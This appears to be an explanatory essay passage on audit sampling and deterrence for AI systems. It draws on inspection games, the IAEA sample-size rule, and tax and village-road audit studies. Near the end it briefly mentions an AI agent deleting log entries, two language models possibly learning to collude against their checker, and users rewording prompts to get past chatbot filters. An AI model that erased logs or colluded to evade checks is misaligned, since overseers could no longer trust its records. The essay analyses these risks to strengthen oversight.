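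Their security guarantee has a deterrence factor, ε. Anyone who cheats is caught with probability at least ε, but may still succeed. In one of their protocols, two parties compute a result from private data, and one sends the other an encrypted version of the calculation. The sender could cheat by altering it, so the protocol requires two versions, and the recipient opens one at random to check it. This gives ε = 1/2. With ten versions, the recipient opens nine, and ε rises to 9/10. By the deterrence condition, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from cheating when ε = 1/2, but only a ninth as large when ε = 9/10.

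Aumann and Lindell define ε so that the required chance of detection depends on how often a party cheats. No protocol can catch a party more than 1% of the time if it cheats only 1% of the time, so a fixed requirement of 50% would be impossible to meet. Similarly, the detection probability in a log audit depends on the number of failures.

The 2026 proposal to monitor AI data centres with network taps also assumes a covert adversary. A country that wants to stay hidden must defeat the taps, the repeated calculations and the guards on every attempt, because one failure would expose it, whereas a country attacking openly could keep trying every method. However, the covert country can rehearse on a copy of the equipment and use only the attacks that worked.

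An operator can also call a mismatch an accident. A hash may fail to match because someone replaced a record, but also because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory or there was an error in the checking software. An operator has little to fear if the auditor accepts every excuse, but honest operators will abandon the arrangement if every fault is treated as fraud.

To deal with false alarms, the proposal suggests testing the system beforehand to learn which ones are typical, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that continues until both sides know the cause. The auditor can also set a limit on the number of mismatches. Suppose tests show that honest equipment produces one mismatch in 10,000 records. An honest operator's sample of 10,000 would contain five or more only about 0.4% of the time, so the auditor could penalise an operator for five or more without proving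 intent. An operator could still hide a few cheats among the genuine accidents.

### Why inspectors randomise

The theory of inspection games began with arms control in the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995). In these games, an inspector with limited resources faces a party that would gain from breaking the rules, and each tries to anticipate the other.

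Suppose an audit costs a regulator €2,000 and always detects cheating, and each detection is worth €100,000 to the regulator. The penalty is nine times what the operator gains by cheating. If the regulator always audits, the operator doesn't cheat and the audits waste money. If the regulator then stops auditing, the operator cheats. A fixed timetable also fails, because the operator can cheat between audits. The outcome is stable only if both sides randomise. The regulator audits with probability 0.1, which makes cheating and honesty equally profitable for the operator. The operator cheats with probability 0.02, at which an audit's expected value to the regulator (0.02 × €100,000) equals its cost.

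Doubling the penalty in this game reduces how often the regulator needs to audit to about 5% of the time, but the operator still cheats 2% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same effect, in which heavier penalties deter misconduct but also weaken the incentive to audit.

The regulator does better if it announces its policy first and can't go back on it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. If the regulator commits to auditing slightly more than 10% of the time, the operator's best response is never to cheat. The regulator announces the probability of an audit, but not the dates. It must keep auditing an operator that it expects to be honest, even though skipping the audit would save money. A published sampling rate and a public random draw make it easy to check that the regulator is keeping its commitment.

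Inspections deter cheating much less when the operator can see them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a few inspections to spread over many periods. The operator sees each inspection, and the inspector can detect only a violation in the same period. Suppose the inspector has one inspection in 12 months, the penalty is nine times the gain, and the operator plans a single violation. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should choose each of the first 11 months with probability 1/21 and the last month with probability 10/21. The inspector tends to wait because the operator can cheat safely once the inspection is over.

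Even against this plan, the operator can expect to make 11/21, or about 52%, of the gain. If the penalty is b times the gain, the fraction is 11/(12 + b), which stays above zero however large the penalty. An auditor of AI logs can avoid this weakness by having the operator commit to all 12 months of records before a random draw picks one month for a complete check. Because every month could still be checked when the operator commits, a penalty 11 times the gain is enough to deter cheating.

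Repeated audits also increase the chance of detection, but only for lasting problems. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the defects in them. The chance of catching a particular defect is 0.8 × 8/20, or 0.32, in one year and 0.69 over three. A missing access control may well last three years, but a bad answer appears in only one hour's log and has one chance of being sampled.

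### The nuclear inspectors' rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't measure every container in a plant, so the *IAEA Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives a rule for the sample size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)),

where N is the number of containers, d is the number someone would have to empty to obtain a worrying quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing all d of them. This is the same calculation that gave 29,500 readings for a log of a million interactions with 100 failures.

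In the manual's example, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium in each. Someone who wants 1,500 kilograms must empty 75 of them. For a 5% chance of missing the theft, the inspectors need

12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) ≈ 469.9,

or 470 containers after rounding up. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the exact calculation gives the same number or at most three fewer in all relevant cases.

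A thief might take a little from each of several groups of containers, so the inspectors set each group's sample as if the whole 1,500 kilograms were missing from that group. In one of the manual's scenarios, the thief spreads the theft over five groups. The chance of missing it is as high as 0.85 in one group, but the chance of missing it in all five is 0.044. In the manual's best sample against a thief who chooses the containers most cleverly, the main group needs 479 checks instead of 470.

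The IAEA sometimes accepts a low chance of detection. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, gives detection goals of 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% for less dangerous material, and 20% for checking the seals on that less dangerous material. At a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, where a thief would need to take 15, inspectors who want a 50% chance of detecting the theft measure only five. A goal of 20% makes sense mainly as a deterrent. Under the deterrence condition, a country would have to lose at least four times as much from exposure as it gained from cheating.

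For an AI system, d is the number of interactions an operator must corrupt to make cheating worthwhile. Guo and colleagues assume that a company secretly running a cheaper model would do so for at least a tenth of requests. In a log of a million, that makes d at least 100,000, and an auditor who can recognise every substituted answer needs to read only 30 interactions for a 95% chance of detecting the substitution. For the same chance of finding at least one of 100 dangerous answers in that log, the auditor would have to read about 30,000. A small audit can therefore deter an operator from cutting costs on a large scale while giving the public almost no information about rare harm.

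### Audited taxpayers and village roads

In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied whether audits change taxpayers' later behaviour, using a British programme of random audits that covered more than 53,000 tax returns. Random selection let them separate the effect of an audit from the differences between people whom a tax office finds suspicious and everyone else.

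Audited taxpayers reported higher tax liabilities for five years afterwards. This brought in 60% to 65% of the total revenue from the audits, so each pound that an audit recovered directly led to at least another £1.50 later. According to Advani's *Who does and doesn't pay taxes*, an audit initially recovered £830 on average. One in three audits found unpaid tax, and those recovered an average of £2,320.

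After tax audits, only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour. A case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, says the most likely explanation is that people find it hard to hide income again once the tax office knows about it, so fear of penalties may not be the reason. An auditor of AI systems could get a similar benefit by rechecking every kind of failure it had found before. But an operator that passed because the sample happened to miss its failures would have little reason to change.

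In a field experiment in Indonesia, Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) tested the threat of an audit more directly by randomly varying the chance of a government audit across more than 600 village road projects. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken treated the gap between their estimate and the village's official costs as missing money. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of money missing from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*.

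That is a fall of almost a third, but most of the shortfall remained even though every village in the group faced an audit. An audit guarantees neither exposure nor punishment, and p in the deterrence condition is the chance of both. Companies with lawyers and compliance staff may respond differently from Indonesian villages or British taxpayers, so these studies can't show what sampling rate would deter an AI company.

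### Where penalties don't deter

The deterrence condition includes the operator's gain but not the harm to victims. Suppose skipping a safety measure saves €1 million and the chance of detection is 1%. A penalty above €99 million makes skipping it unprofitable on average, but an operator that misjudges the odds may skip it anyway. If the result is a disaster that kills thousands of people, no fine can make up for it. Larger gains are also harder to deter. If skipping the measure saves €1 billion, the penalty must exceed €99 billion, and a company can't lose more than it is worth.

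An operator that doesn't know its system gives wrong drug doses hasn't decided to cheat, so auditing has no decision to deter. The threat of a penalty may encourage the operator to look for failures, but it may also discourage looking if the law punishes known failures more severely than unknown ones. To find failures the operator doesn't know about, the auditor has to take a large enough sample.

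Weak enforcement has the same effect as a smaller sample. If the audit exposes a cheat 10% of the time but the regulator penalises only one exposed cheat in five, the chance that a cheat is penalised is 2%. To deter cheating, the penalty must then be 49 times the gain instead of nine times, assuming that operators who escape punishment keep what they gained. Long delays also weaken the threat. In the ChatGPT case, the publishers were still asking for sanctions in July 2026 over a sample that OpenAI had delivered the previous December.

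The penalty sometimes falls on a different party from the one that adapts to the audit. A user who learns which wording gets past a chatbot's filters loses nothing when a regulator fines the company. The fine may lead the company to improve its filters, but the user can then look for new wording.

An AI agent that deletes log entries doesn't pay the fine either. Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing penalties with training rewards. In their experiments, one language model wrote code and another checked it, while a separate program kept adjusting the rewards for both. This reduced confident but wrong answers on programming tests by up to 52%. The rewards change a model's weights during training, so they have no effect on a deployed model whose weights stay fixed. The researchers also warn that the two models might learn to collude.
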